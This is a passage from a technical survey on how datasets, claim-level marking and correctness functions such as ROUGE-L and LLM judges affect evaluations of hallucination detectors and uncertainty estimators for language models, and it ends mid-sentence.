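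Later researchers had good reason to keep the pair. It covers both reading and recall, and both uniform and varied answer lengths, with answers short enough to mark automatically. It also allows comparison with earlier work. Lin and colleagues used both datasets and added Natural Questions. But the datasets differ in two ways at once, so if an estimator does better on one, the cause could be the passage or the length of the answers.

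### TRIVIA+ and its seven requirements

Chen and colleagues listed the properties that a dataset for testing hallucination detectors should have, then built TRIVIA+ to have all of them.

| Property | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations that arise naturally | Errors written on request are easier to detect |
| Test labels that humans have verified | Unreliable labels give misleading scores |
| Long source texts | They are common in practice and hard for people to check |
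| Training labels with realistic mistakes | Developers often have to train detectors on imperfect labels |
| Both contradictions and unsupported additions | Detectors may handle the two differently |
| Responses from several models | One model's errors may not be typical |
| Several subject areas | A detector should work outside the area it was built for |

None of the 23 earlier datasets they examined had all seven properties. The same team wrote the list and the dataset, so this is less of an independent endorsement than it may seem. They also acknowledge that the list isn't exhaustive. The fourth property doesn't matter for estimators that need no training labels, such as semantic entropy.

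Strong evidence supports the first property. HaluEval contains false answers that researchers asked a model to write. A detector trained on HaluEval's labels reached an F1 of 0.996 there, but similar training gave only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. (F1 combines the share of hallucinations that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) Answers written on request are particularly unsuitable for uncertainty tests, because a model can write a requested falsehood without being unsure of the truth.

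TRIVIA+ takes its questions and source texts from five existing datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The researchers gave the questions to a large commercial model from 2024 and kept only the ones where the model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer. This filtering raised the proportion of likely errors without altering any response. Two smaller open models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions. The source texts in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters and the longest has 94,000, while those in the question-answering part of RAGTruth average 1,300.

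Eighteen trained annotators labelled each sentence of the responses as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (a remark that makes no factual claim relevant to the question). For the first third of the data, two people labelled each item. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, followed by another two if there was still no clear majority. The researchers then removed several of the weaker annotators and had three people label each remaining item.

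Each response gets the strictest label given to any of its sentences. One answer gives the correct dates for the Battle of Gettysburg and adds that there were more than 50,000 casualties. That number isn't in the source, so the whole answer is labeled unfaithful, even though it answers the question correctly. Of the 3,224 responses, 1,123 (35%) were labeled unfaithful.

The work was difficult even for trained annotators, who were individually right about 77% of the time. Pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A source text lets annotators work without outside knowledge, but the work is still hard when the text is long.

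### Detectors and deliberately wrong labels

The dataset also includes four sets of labels that contain mistakes. One set comes from an LLM judge, which was right 74.9% of the time. Another uses the labels of a randomly chosen annotator wherever that person disagreed with the final decision. A third replaces some final labels at random with labels from dissenting annotators. The fourth flips labels at random.

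Using the judge's labels as the answer key greatly inflated some of Chen and colleagues' results. A detector that prompts a language model with a few solved examples had an F1 of 0.692 against the human labels and 0.929 against the judge's. A detector trained on human labels rose only from 0.663 to 0.708. Detectors that resemble the judge probably make similar mistakes, which the judge's labels count as correct. Random flips instead lowered the first detector's score to 0.613. Santilli and colleagues describe this problem, in which marking errors favour some methods over others.

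Mistakes in the training labels did less harm. They lowered the trained detector's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, and hardly affected detectors that use only a few examples. The paper's experiments showed no significant difference between realistic and random mistakes, although its introduction claims that realistic ones hurt more.

With correct labels, the best detector on TRIVIA+ was an ordinary LLM judge with a carefully written prompt, which had an F1 of 0.694. SelfCheckGPT is closer to an uncertainty estimator, since it compares a response with other sampled answers. Its better version had an AUROC of 0.795 on TRIVIA+ but only 0.586 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which is not far above chance. Chen and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which wrote the RAGTruth responses, so the scores don't directly measure the original models'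 uncertainty. Even so, a researcher who used only one of these datasets would have formed a very different opinion of the method depending on which one they chose.

### When the answer is too easy to find

The main objection to open-book questions is that capable models make few errors when the source text contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages for this reason. In RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 510 of its 989 question-answering responses, but GPT-4 did so in only 48. Current models may well make even fewer errors, and a test with few errors gives imprecise results.

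Longer texts are one possible remedy. On TRIVIA+, detectors' F1 scores were 0.09 to 0.23 lower for sources over 5,000 characters than for sources under 1,000. But the responses to long sources also contained fewer hallucinations, at 27.8% against 40.0%, and F1 tends to fall when hallucinations are rarer. A detector that always catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 30% of good responses would have an F1 of 0.71 at the higher rate and 0.62 at the lower one, a drop of 0.09 with no change in its ability. The lower hallucination rate could therefore account for the smallest drop in the study but not the largest.

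The lower hallucination rate also suggests that length alone doesn't make a question hard. In TRIVIA+, questions from DROP, a dataset that requires reasoning over a paragraph, had the highest rate, at 50.0%. Questions based on medical texts about COVID-19 had the lowest, at 14.4%. Someone who needs more errors should therefore look for both longer documents and questions that require the model to combine information or calculate. The commercial model still had a rate of 18.4%, but the questions were chosen because its answers looked wrong, so its rate on ordinary questions was probably lower.

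Another remedy is to include unanswerable questions, since even a model that reads well may fail to notice that the answer is missing. These make up a third of SQuAD 2.0 but only 1.3% of CoQA, which is too few to help. SQuAD 2.0 has been public since 2018, so models may have seen its questions in training, and newly written ones would be safer. Researchers must also decide in advance how to treat a refusal. *LUMINA* avoids this decision by using only the answerable questions from HalluRAG, but this discards the items most likely to cause a strong model to make errors.

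Researchers can also supply passages that conflict. If one web page gives a shop's closing time as six and another as eight, a model can't simply copy the answer. This may well produce more errors, but it makes answers harder to mark, which removes some of the advantage of using source texts. Chen and colleagues tell their annotators to resolve conflicts by considering how recent and authoritative each source is, and two careful people could weigh those differently. If a model's samples are split evenly between "six" and "eight", the split may also reflect the evidence accurately. Conflicting passages are therefore useful only if the question or the prompt makes clear which source should prevail, for example by asking for the time on the more recently updated page.

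## The case for open-ended questions and long answers

People ask chatbots to explain a diagnosis, compare two laws or describe someone's career, and a single name or date can't answer these requests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) calls open-ended writing the dominant use of language models today, but gives no usage figures. If this is roughly right, tests on short answers leave out most of the situations where an uncertainty score would be useful.

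A method that works on two-word answers may also fail on paragraphs. Semantic entropy can group ten short answers by meaning, but ten biographies of one person will include different facts in a different order. No two imply each other, so each forms its own group and the entropy is at its maximum whether the facts are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues met the same problem when they considered regenerating a biography one sentence at a time. One sample would describe the person's family and the next their profession, which shows uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves.

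Token probabilities have a similar weakness. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence listing an actress's films as *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*. The films could come in any order, so several titles are plausible at the start of the list and each gets a fairly low probability, even though all three are correct.

Open-ended questions can also produce more errors than older short-answer datasets now do. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search, and about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are thought to be faulty. On their own open-ended questions, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, had a hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without it. However, questions that call for long answers aren't always hard. Fan and colleagues give a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5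 family, even without browsing, on LongFact, an older long-answer dataset about well-documented topics.

### Required length and incidental length

A model can write a long answer to a question that doesn't need one. Asked for the capital of Australia, it may write a paragraph on Canberra's founding, population and parliament building. The required length of an answer is the length of the shortest complete one, which here is a single word. Any further length is incidental and comes from the model's style or the prompt. A request for a biography has a greater required length because no single word or phrase would satisfy it.

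You can tell a factoid question from one that requires a long answer by writing the shortest complete answer yourself. If a few words are enough, it is a factoid question, however much the model writes. If you need several sentences that each state different facts, the question requires a long answer.

By this test, the five datasets in Farquhar and colleagues' main evaluation consist mostly of short-answer questions. The researchers ran each dataset twice, prompting once for a full sentence and once for the most concise answer possible, so only the incidental length of the answers changed. This comparison shows how well an estimator works when answers contain extra wording, but it gives little evidence about how well it works on passages that contain many facts.

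Bang and colleagues automated a rough version of the test for LongWiki. A language model reads a section of a Wikipedia page and writes a prompt, such as "Describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion." It then drafts an answer from the same section, and the researchers discard the prompt if the draft has fewer than four sentences. A model can pad its draft, so this is less strict than writing the shortest complete answer, and it's worth checking a few dozen prompts by hand.

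Even a dataset designed for long answers can include questions that don't need them. One HalluHard question concerns a mechanic on trial for assault. A witness would testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic said he was going to visit his mother in a city 1,000 miles away. The question ends, "Is the testimony admissible?", which needs only a yes or a no, although a lawyer would want the reasons. Another question asks for five Scala programming libraries. The answer can be just five names, but that still gives a grader five items to mark.

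TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, is a borderline case. It limits answers to one or two sentences. The reference answer to "What happens if you wake a sleepwalker?" is that nothing in particular happens. A grader can mark this single claim much like a factoid answer, but a model can word it in many ways. Longer replies often add something the reference leaves out. When asked who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", Llama 3.1 models replied that people often attribute it to Sigmund Freud without solid evidence. The reference answer is only that the source is unknown, and Bang and colleagues report that the models' reply counted as wrong.

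Many studies also use TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, taking the option with the highest total log-probability as the model's answer. Bang and colleagues found more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the set, on which this method marked Llama 3.1 405B wrong although the model may have been right. An uncertainty study that uses TruthfulQA should therefore have the model write its answers. Even then, results on sentences shouldn't be used in place of results on paragraphs.

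### Marking a passage claim by claim

A single right-or-wrong grade works poorly for a passage that mixes true and false claims. Suppose a passage counts as wrong if any of its claims is false, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false. A passage of 20 claims then has a 64% chance of being wrong, and one of 100 claims has a 99% chance. Almost every long passage would count as an error, leaving few correct passages to compare with the errors when computing the AUROC.

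If a more lenient rule called a passage wrong only when more than 10% of its claims were false, passages with 9% and 11% false claims would get opposite marks, while passages with 11% and 90% would get the same one. With a single uncertainty score for the whole passage, a reader also can't tell which sentence to check.

Claim-level marking avoids these problems by giving each claim its own mark:

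1. **Split the passage.** A person or a language model rewrites it as short statements that make sense on their own, leaving out opinions and anything else that nobody could verify. From a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress, for instance, Bang and colleagues extract the claim "The Empress of Japan's flag has a white background."
2. **Check each claim against evidence.** For LongWiki, a program finds Wikipedia pages whose titles match names in the prompt and cuts them into passages of 256 tokens. It passes the five that best match the claim to a language model, which decides whether they support it.
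3. **Combine the marks, if necessary.** The simplest summary is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

An uncertainty study can often skip the last step. If the estimator scores each claim, the researcher can pair that score with the claim's mark and calculate the AUROC over claims instead of passages.

### How F1@K works

Precision alone favours models that write very little, because a response with one safe claim gets a perfect score. LongWiki therefore also measures recall@K, the number of supported claims divided by a fixed quota K, which Bang and colleagues set at 32. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall@K. If a response makes N claims, of which S have support and S is no more than K, the formula simplifies to:

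F1@K = 2S / (N + K)

The table applies it to three invented responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Recall@32 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Long | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The long response has the highest F1@32 despite its 16 unsupported claims. This makes F1@K a poor correctness function for testing uncertainty, though it may be reasonable when the aim is to reward models for giving plenty of correct information. Under Agnimo and colleagues' cutoff of 0.5, only the short response would count as an error.

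Quantity can outweigh precision with real models too. In Bang and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 65%, compared with 57% for Llama 3.1 405B, but Llama had the higher F1@32 (62% against 59%) because it made more supported claims. Precision is a better measure than F1@32 for testing whether an estimator detects false statements, and the marks on individual claims are better still.

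LongWiki has 250 prompts, all based on the better-known half of the Wikipedia pages in its source collection. It leaves out rarer subjects because models might decline too many prompts about them. This makes it less useful for studying the obscure facts that models are most likely to be unsure about.

### FactualBio and questions rebuilt from claims

Farquhar and colleagues used FactualBio, a small set of biographies they marked by hand, in an early attempt to test semantic entropy on paragraphs. Its 21 subjects, chosen at random, had Wikipedia pages but not much detailed coverage elsewhere. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the biographies, which averaged 442 characters. Of their 150 claims, 45 (30%) were false.

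To avoid the problem of varying order, the researchers turned each claim back into questions. Suppose a biography claims that a painter was born in Leeds. A language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, such as "Where was she born?" GPT-4 then answers each question three times in as few words as possible, using the biography up to that point as context. If it answers Leeds twice and York once, adding the original claim makes three answers of Leeds and one of York, which gives an entropy of 0.56. Four different cities would give 1.39. The claim's uncertainty score is the average entropy over all six questions.

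Including the original claim helps when GPT-4 misreads a question, because its answers then disagree with the claim and raise the entropy. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer. If more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set the uncertainty to its maximum.

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC on these biographies than either a version of P(True) adapted for paragraphs or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) gave slightly better accuracy once the system had rejected the most doubtful fifth of the claims. Most of semantic entropy's errors came from the rebuilt questions, which sometimes were not about the claim's main point. The method also took a lot of computation, since six questions with three answers each make 18 answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole dataset.

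FactualBio showed that a method designed for short answers could work on paragraphs after substantial changes. However, it covers one model from 2023 and only 21 people, which is too few for a difference of a few points between two estimators to mean much.

### HalluEntity and errors within a sentence

HalluEntity labels pieces of text smaller than a claim. Yeh and colleagues took 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 from FActScore, a 2023 dataset that includes short claims marked as true or false. GPT-4o divided the biographies into units averaging 1.6 words and used the claims to label them, and the researchers then checked the labels. In a sentence about the actor Lanny Flaherty, the unit "American" is correct, but the unit "December 18, 1949" is a false date of birth. Of the 18,785 units, 15% are hallucinated.

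The researchers tested five estimators that score every token, and averaged the scores within each unit. The preprint, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), gives these results using probabilities from Llama 3 8B:

| Estimator | What it measures | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Negative log-probability of the token | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Entropy | Spread of probability over possible next tokens | 0.57 | 0.18 |
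| Claim-conditioned probability | Probability of alternatives that agree with the token, relative to those that contradict it | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| SAR | Negative log-probability, weighted by how much removing the token changes the sentence's meaning | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Focus | Uncertainty of keywords only, plus some uncertainty carried over from earlier tokens | 0.78 | 0.40 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when a detector finds many hallucinations with few false alarms. Random scores would give about 0.15 here, because that is the share of hallucinated units, so likelihood and entropy did barely better than chance.

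Part of Focus's lead may come from its giving a score of zero to every word except keywords, which are mostly names, nouns and numbers. The hallucination rate was 31% among proper nouns and 12% among prepositions and similar words, so an estimator that ignores prepositions would beat chance even if its probabilities contained no information. Focus also flagged many correct names. A fairer test would compare the estimators on names and numbers alone.

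As in Chen and colleagues' test of ReDeEP, one model wrote the text and others processed it, so the scores may not reflect GPT-3.5's own uncertainty. This could be one reason larger models brought little improvement. The gain was below 0.01 in most of the pairs Yeh and colleagues compared. The study also leaves out semantic entropy, which produces no score for individual tokens.

Marking at this level shows where errors occur. The hallucination rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six words. But token probabilities tended to show more uncertainty at the start of a sentence, where there are many ways to begin. A score for the whole biography would have hidden this mismatch.

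More recent detectors verify facts instead of measuring uncertainty. *Enoki* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.797 and an AUPRC of 0.55 on HalluEntity for its best system. The AUROC is only slightly higher than Focus's, but the higher AUPRC suggests considerably fewer false alarms for the same number of hallucinations found. Marking at this level can also be done outside biographies. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labels names and similar items in responses to medical and mathematical prompts.

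### Errors that carry over into later turns

HalluHard extends claim-level marking to conversations. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code. A language model playing the user writes the follow-up questions, and each conversation has three turns. The prompt for the model under test includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

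Outside coding, a judge extracts claims from each response and checks five of them. It searches the web for up to five rounds and can read full documents, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the dataset covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but the dataset's questions must have answers that don't change over time. Content failures like this one were more common than source failures. For GPT-5.2-thinking with web search, 6.4% of claims about research questions failed on the source and 51.6% on the content.

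Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose in later turns for legal, medical and research questions but fell for coding, apparently because the follow-up coding questions were narrower. Single-turn datasets can't show whether errors are repeated or how their rate changes during a conversation.

Fan and colleagues measured hallucination rates but didn't test uncertainty estimators, so anyone using HalluHard to test them has to generate new responses and grade them. They should also grade sources and content separately. A model may give a true statement with high confidence but cite the wrong reference, and an estimator that gives the statement a low uncertainty score shouldn't be penalized for the bad reference.

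### Faulty splits, linked claims and cautious answers

Claim-level marking adds steps, and each step can introduce errors. The sentence about the Empress's flag describes its chrysanthemum design as smaller than the one on another flag, but none of the three claims that Bang and colleagues list includes the size, so the marking would have missed an error about it. Checking the claims is also difficult. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to mark some 120 claims from ten HalluHard responses. They agreed on 92.5% of the judgments about content, and the automatic judge matched their consensus on 87.9%. Yeh and colleagues found claims marked as unsupported only because Wikipedia didn't mention the fact, and corrected some of these labels after a Google search.

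Because of these problems, researchers should check a sample of both the splits and the marks by hand. Claims that no available source can settle should get their own label instead of counting as false. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every split in FactualBio, which suggests that splitting short, simple biographies is manageable. Legal arguments and technical explanations are probably harder to split.

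Claims in the same passage also tend to be wrong together. If a model confuses two people with the same name, the birthplace, education and career may all be wrong. Treating the claims as independent therefore overstates the precision of the results. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of claims per passage and ρ is the correlation within a passage. FactualBio has about seven claims per person. If ρ were 0.3, its 150 claims would carry roughly as much information as 53 independent ones. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole passages, rather than single claims, when they estimate the margin of error.

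Dependence can also affect the uncertainty scores. Once a model has wrongly written that a chemist lived in Vienna, "University of Vienna" becomes a likely continuation, so the second error gets a low uncertainty score. The rebuilt questions in FactualBio may not fully solve this, because GPT-4's prompt includes the earlier text when it answers them. A researcher could ask the questions again without that text and see how much the scores change.

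Finally, a model can avoid errors by saying less. F1@K penalizes this, but a low score can then result from either too few claims or false ones. Checking a fixed number of claims per response, which Fan and colleagues argue reduces the problem, stops long responses from dominating the average, but a model that makes only five safe claims would still get a perfect result. For an uncertainty study, it is better to report the number of claims per response alongside the claim-level AUROC. If one model makes 30 claims per biography and another makes 8, the second has probably left out many of the doubtful facts that the estimator was supposed to detect.

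## Can each answer be marked right or wrong reliably?

Suppose someone asks a model, "When was Pride and Prejudice written?", and it replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". Most people would accept the reply, but several common correctness functions mark it wrong. The example comes from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), which compares how hallucination detectors perform under different correctness functions. (Austen drafted the novel in the 1790s, so the reference is itself a little loose, but graders normally mark against the reference.)

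### Four ways to mark one answer

Exact match checks whether the model's reply is the same string as the reference answer, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. If the reference answer is "1813" and the model replies with a twelve-word sentence, exact match marks the reply wrong.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Here the sequence is "1813". Recall is the share of the reference's words that are in this sequence, which is 1/1. Precision is the share of the reply's words that are in it, which is 1/12. The usual ROUGE-L score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2/13, or about 0.15. Computing the AUROC requires marking each reply right or wrong, so researchers also have to choose a threshold. This reply counts as wrong at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 but right at 0.1, and researchers have used all three.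 Some use recall alone with a threshold of 1, which accepts any reply that contains all the reference's words in order, including this one.

Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. Sentence-BERT makes one embedding per text and compares the two, while BERTScore compares the texts token by token. A bare year has little in common with a sentence about a novelist, so the reply would probably score below a strict threshold such as 0.9, one of two that Santilli and colleagues tried with Sentence-BERT. The reply might pass a lower threshold, but so might the same sentence with "1815" in place of "1813", because changing one digit may barely affect the embedding.

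Farquhar and colleagues ask an LLM judge whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one in the context of the question, and tell it to reply only yes or no. A capable model should answer yes here. AlignScore, a related method, uses a much smaller model trained specifically to check whether two texts agree.

Janiak and colleagues also give examples of two other problems: a wrong number in a familiar phrase and a right answer in different words. The table shows how four functions would treat all three replies.

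| Correctness function | "…published in 1813" (reference: "1813") | "23 episodes" (reference: "24 episodes") | "Elevation" (reference: "Relief", on what a topographic map shows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | wrong (0.15) | right (0.50) | wrong (0) |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | right (1.00) | wrong (0.50) | wrong (0) |
| A good LLM judge | right | wrong | probably right |

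Scoring software can also introduce errors. ROUGE-2 and BLEU are similar to ROUGE-L but compare groups of adjacent words. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used code for these metrics returns a ROUGE-2 score of zero if either text has fewer than two words, and a BLEU score of zero if either has fewer than four. That code gives the answer "1813" a score of zero against the reference "1813". Most reference answers in the datasets it examined have only one or two words.

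### Which functions agree with people

Santilli and colleagues compared correctness functions with human graders on 450 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The questions came in equal numbers from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Four annotators judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. They had to ignore their own knowledge and allow extra detail that didn't contradict the reference.

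The LLM judge (a larger Qwen model) and AlignScore agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Most of the other word-overlap and embedding methods did poorly, and some showed no agreement because their thresholds gave nearly every answer the same mark. BERTScore ranked below the top three even though the researchers had chosen its threshold to maximize agreement with human graders. The best threshold also varied by dataset, so a value that works on TriviaQA may not work on SimpleQA.

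ROUGE-L recall can pass a reply that lists several possible answers. For example, "1811, 1812 or 1813" passes if the reference is any one of those years, even though the reply doesn't commit to one. An estimator would be right to give this reply a high uncertainty score, but the test would count that score as a mistake.

The study covers only one model, from the same family as the judge, so the judge may be less accurate on answers written in another style. The annotators' instructions also mean that their marks measure agreement with the reference answer, which isn't always correct.

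Janiak and colleagues had three volunteers mark each of 200 answers that Mistral 7B, another small open model, gave to NQ-Open questions. Agreement with the human consensus was 0.723 for the judge, GPT-4o mini, and 0.142 for ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. These figures match Cohen's kappa, which, like Fleiss' kappa, is 0 at chance level, so they shouldn't be read as percentages. The precision and recall in the same paper imply that the judge gave the same mark as people on 86.5% of the answers and ROUGE-L did on 48.5%.

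The researchers deliberately chose a sample with many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Their figures imply that the two disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers. This makes sense for studying ROUGE's failures, but it exaggerates how often they happen. An ordinary sample would have more easy cases that both functions mark correctly, so the gap between them would probably be smaller.

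The same figures show that both functions were too strict. ROUGE marked 167 answers wrong, but people accepted 100 of them. The judge, the better function, marked 91 wrong, but people accepted 24 of them, so about a quarter of its supposed errors in this sample were correct answers.

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six groups of hallucination metrics on 37 models and found that the metrics often disagreed with human judgments. Evaluation by language models, particularly GPT-4, gave the best results overall.

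### What happens to the ranking of estimators

Changing the correctness function can change which estimator appears to be best. The table gives some of Janiak and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, with no worked examples in the prompt. The estimators EigenScore and eRank measure how varied the model's internal representations are.

| Estimator | AUROC with ROUGE-L marks | AUROC with the judge's marks |
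|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. Perplexity falls the most, with its AUROC dropping by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calculates its much-quoted drop of "45.9%" by dividing this difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the starting figure, as people usually do for a percentage drop, gives 31.5%. Neither percentage accounts for chance being an AUROC of 0.5. Measured as AUROC above chance, perplexity's apparent ability fell by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

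This was also an extreme case. ROUGE marked only 7.8% of the answers right, compared with 39.0% for the judge, so the two AUROCs were computed on very different sets of errors. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, perplexity's AUROC fell only from 0.709 to 0.700, and on TriviaQA it rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

Putting five worked examples with very short answers in the prompt reduced the problem for Mistral, and the AUROC of its perplexity then fell from 0.804 to 0.632. For Llama, the average AUROC of perplexity over the three datasets was almost the same with either function once the prompt included examples. Researchers who have to use word overlap should therefore show the model the answer format they want, although the model may not follow it.

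Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much someone could improve a method's ranking by choosing the correctness function. They counted how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three, first using an average over several LLM judges and then using whichever correctness function suited that method best. The rate rose from 12.5% to 44% for perplexity, from 12.5% to 33% for semantic entropy, and from 37.5% to 69% for the sequence probability of the model's most likely answer.

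A team can make this kind of selection in good faith by trying several functions and publishing the one with the clearest results. Choosing the function and its threshold before calculating any AUROC prevents this.

### Random marking errors

Marking errors matter even when they have nothing to do with the uncertainty scores. Suppose that a is the share of answers marked wrong that are truly wrong, and b is the share of answers marked right that are truly right. The measured AUROC compares a random answer marked wrong with a random answer marked right. There are four possibilities for such a pair:

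| The answer marked wrong is | The answer marked right is | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | ab | true AUROC |
| wrong | wrong | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| right | right | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| right | wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − true AUROC |

In the two middle rows, both answers are truly of the same kind, so either is equally likely to have the higher score. In the last row both marks are false, so the order reverses. Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and simplifying gives:

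measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

With perfect marking, a and b are both 1 and the measured AUROC equals the true AUROC. Santilli and colleagues give a longer version of the same formula. It assumes that marking errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, both among truly right answers and among truly wrong ones.

The damage from mismarked answers depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the correctness function. Kuhn and colleagues' largest model was right on 50.6% of TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of CoQA questions. Suppose a function mismarks 10% of answers at random on both datasets. Out of 1,000 CoQA answers, it marks as wrong about 159 of the 177 wrong answers and about 82 of the 823 right ones. Only about 66% of the answers marked wrong are truly wrong, so a is 0.66. On TriviaQA, a is 0.90 because right and wrong answers are almost equally common.

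The next table shows what happens to an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.80. The last two rows are hypothetical but closer to what a strong model would achieve on an easy dataset.

| Model's accuracy | Apparent errors that are real, with 10% mismarked | Measured AUROC, 10% mismarked | Measured AUROC, 2% mismarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.6% (TriviaQA) | 90% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 82.3% (CoQA) | 66% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
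| 95% | 32% | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 98% | 16% | 0.55 | 0.65 |

When a model is 98% accurate, a correctness function that mismarks one answer in fifty halves the uncertainty estimator's lead over chance. A correctness function that was good enough for 2023 models may therefore be inadequate for a newer, more accurate model on the same questions.

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula, in which p is the share of answers mismarked at random:

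measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

This is the same as 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − 2p), which is the general formula with a and b both equal to 1 − p. They have that value when right and wrong answers are equally common, as the derivation in the paper's appendix assumes. With p at 0.1, the simpler formula lowers a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74, whatever the accuracy. That is correct for TriviaQA here but too high for CoQA.

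Random marking errors shrink every estimator's lead over chance by the same factor on a given set of answers. If a and b add up to more than 1, the expected ranking stays the same, but the smaller gaps take more questions to detect. Comparisons between datasets are less safe because the factor can differ from one dataset to another. In Kuhn and colleagues' study, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. With 10% random mismarking on both, an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.91 on each dataset would appear to score 0.83 and 0.76. The actual errors were probably less uniform, so this example doesn't explain the published gap, but marking errors alone could produce a gap of that size.

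Random errors can't explain Janiak and colleagues' results for Mistral, however. If ROUGE were just a noisier version of the judge, it would give AUROCs closer to 0.5, but it gave higher ones. Its mistakes must therefore have been correlated with the uncertainty scores, most likely because of answer length. Santilli and colleagues point out another possible link, that unusual words may raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference. An LLM judge may also favour an estimator that relies on the same model, such as P(True), much as the judge's labels on TRIVIA+ favoured a detector that resembled the judge.

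Researchers can estimate a and b by having people mark two random samples, one of answers the function marked wrong and one of answers it marked right. If a and b are near 90%, samples of 100 answers give each estimate a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Researchers can then rearrange the formula to get a corrected AUROC, but only if the marking errors look unrelated to the scores. A simple check is to compare the scores of mismarked and correctly marked answers, separately for answers that are truly right and truly wrong.

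### Using several judges

The same answer can get different marks from LLM judges if the prompt or the judge model changes, or if the same judge marks it again with some randomness. Ielanskyi and colleagues reduce this variation by calculating a separate AUROC from each of several judges' marks and averaging the results. Their judges came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek families and used two prompts.

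With a single judge, the standard deviation of the result was as high as 0.04, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.08. Many published differences between estimators are smaller than that margin. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten added little benefit. Because each judge's reply is only a few tokens long, the judge calls for all the experiments cost only about $40.

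These figures measure how much the judges differ from one another, not how far their average is from the truth. If every judge is too strict with wordy answers, the average will be too. Averaging AUROCs also does not correct the bias towards 0.5, since the average of several results that are all too low is still too low.

Combining the judges' marks by majority vote before calculating the AUROC can reduce marking errors. If five judges each mismark a random 10% of answers independently, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1%. Real judges share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A study can use the vote to get better marks and also report a separate AUROC for each judge to show how much the result depends on the judge. Judges from different model families are preferable because they are less likely to share mistakes.

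Disagreement among judges can also help find faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found that most had obvious labelling faults:

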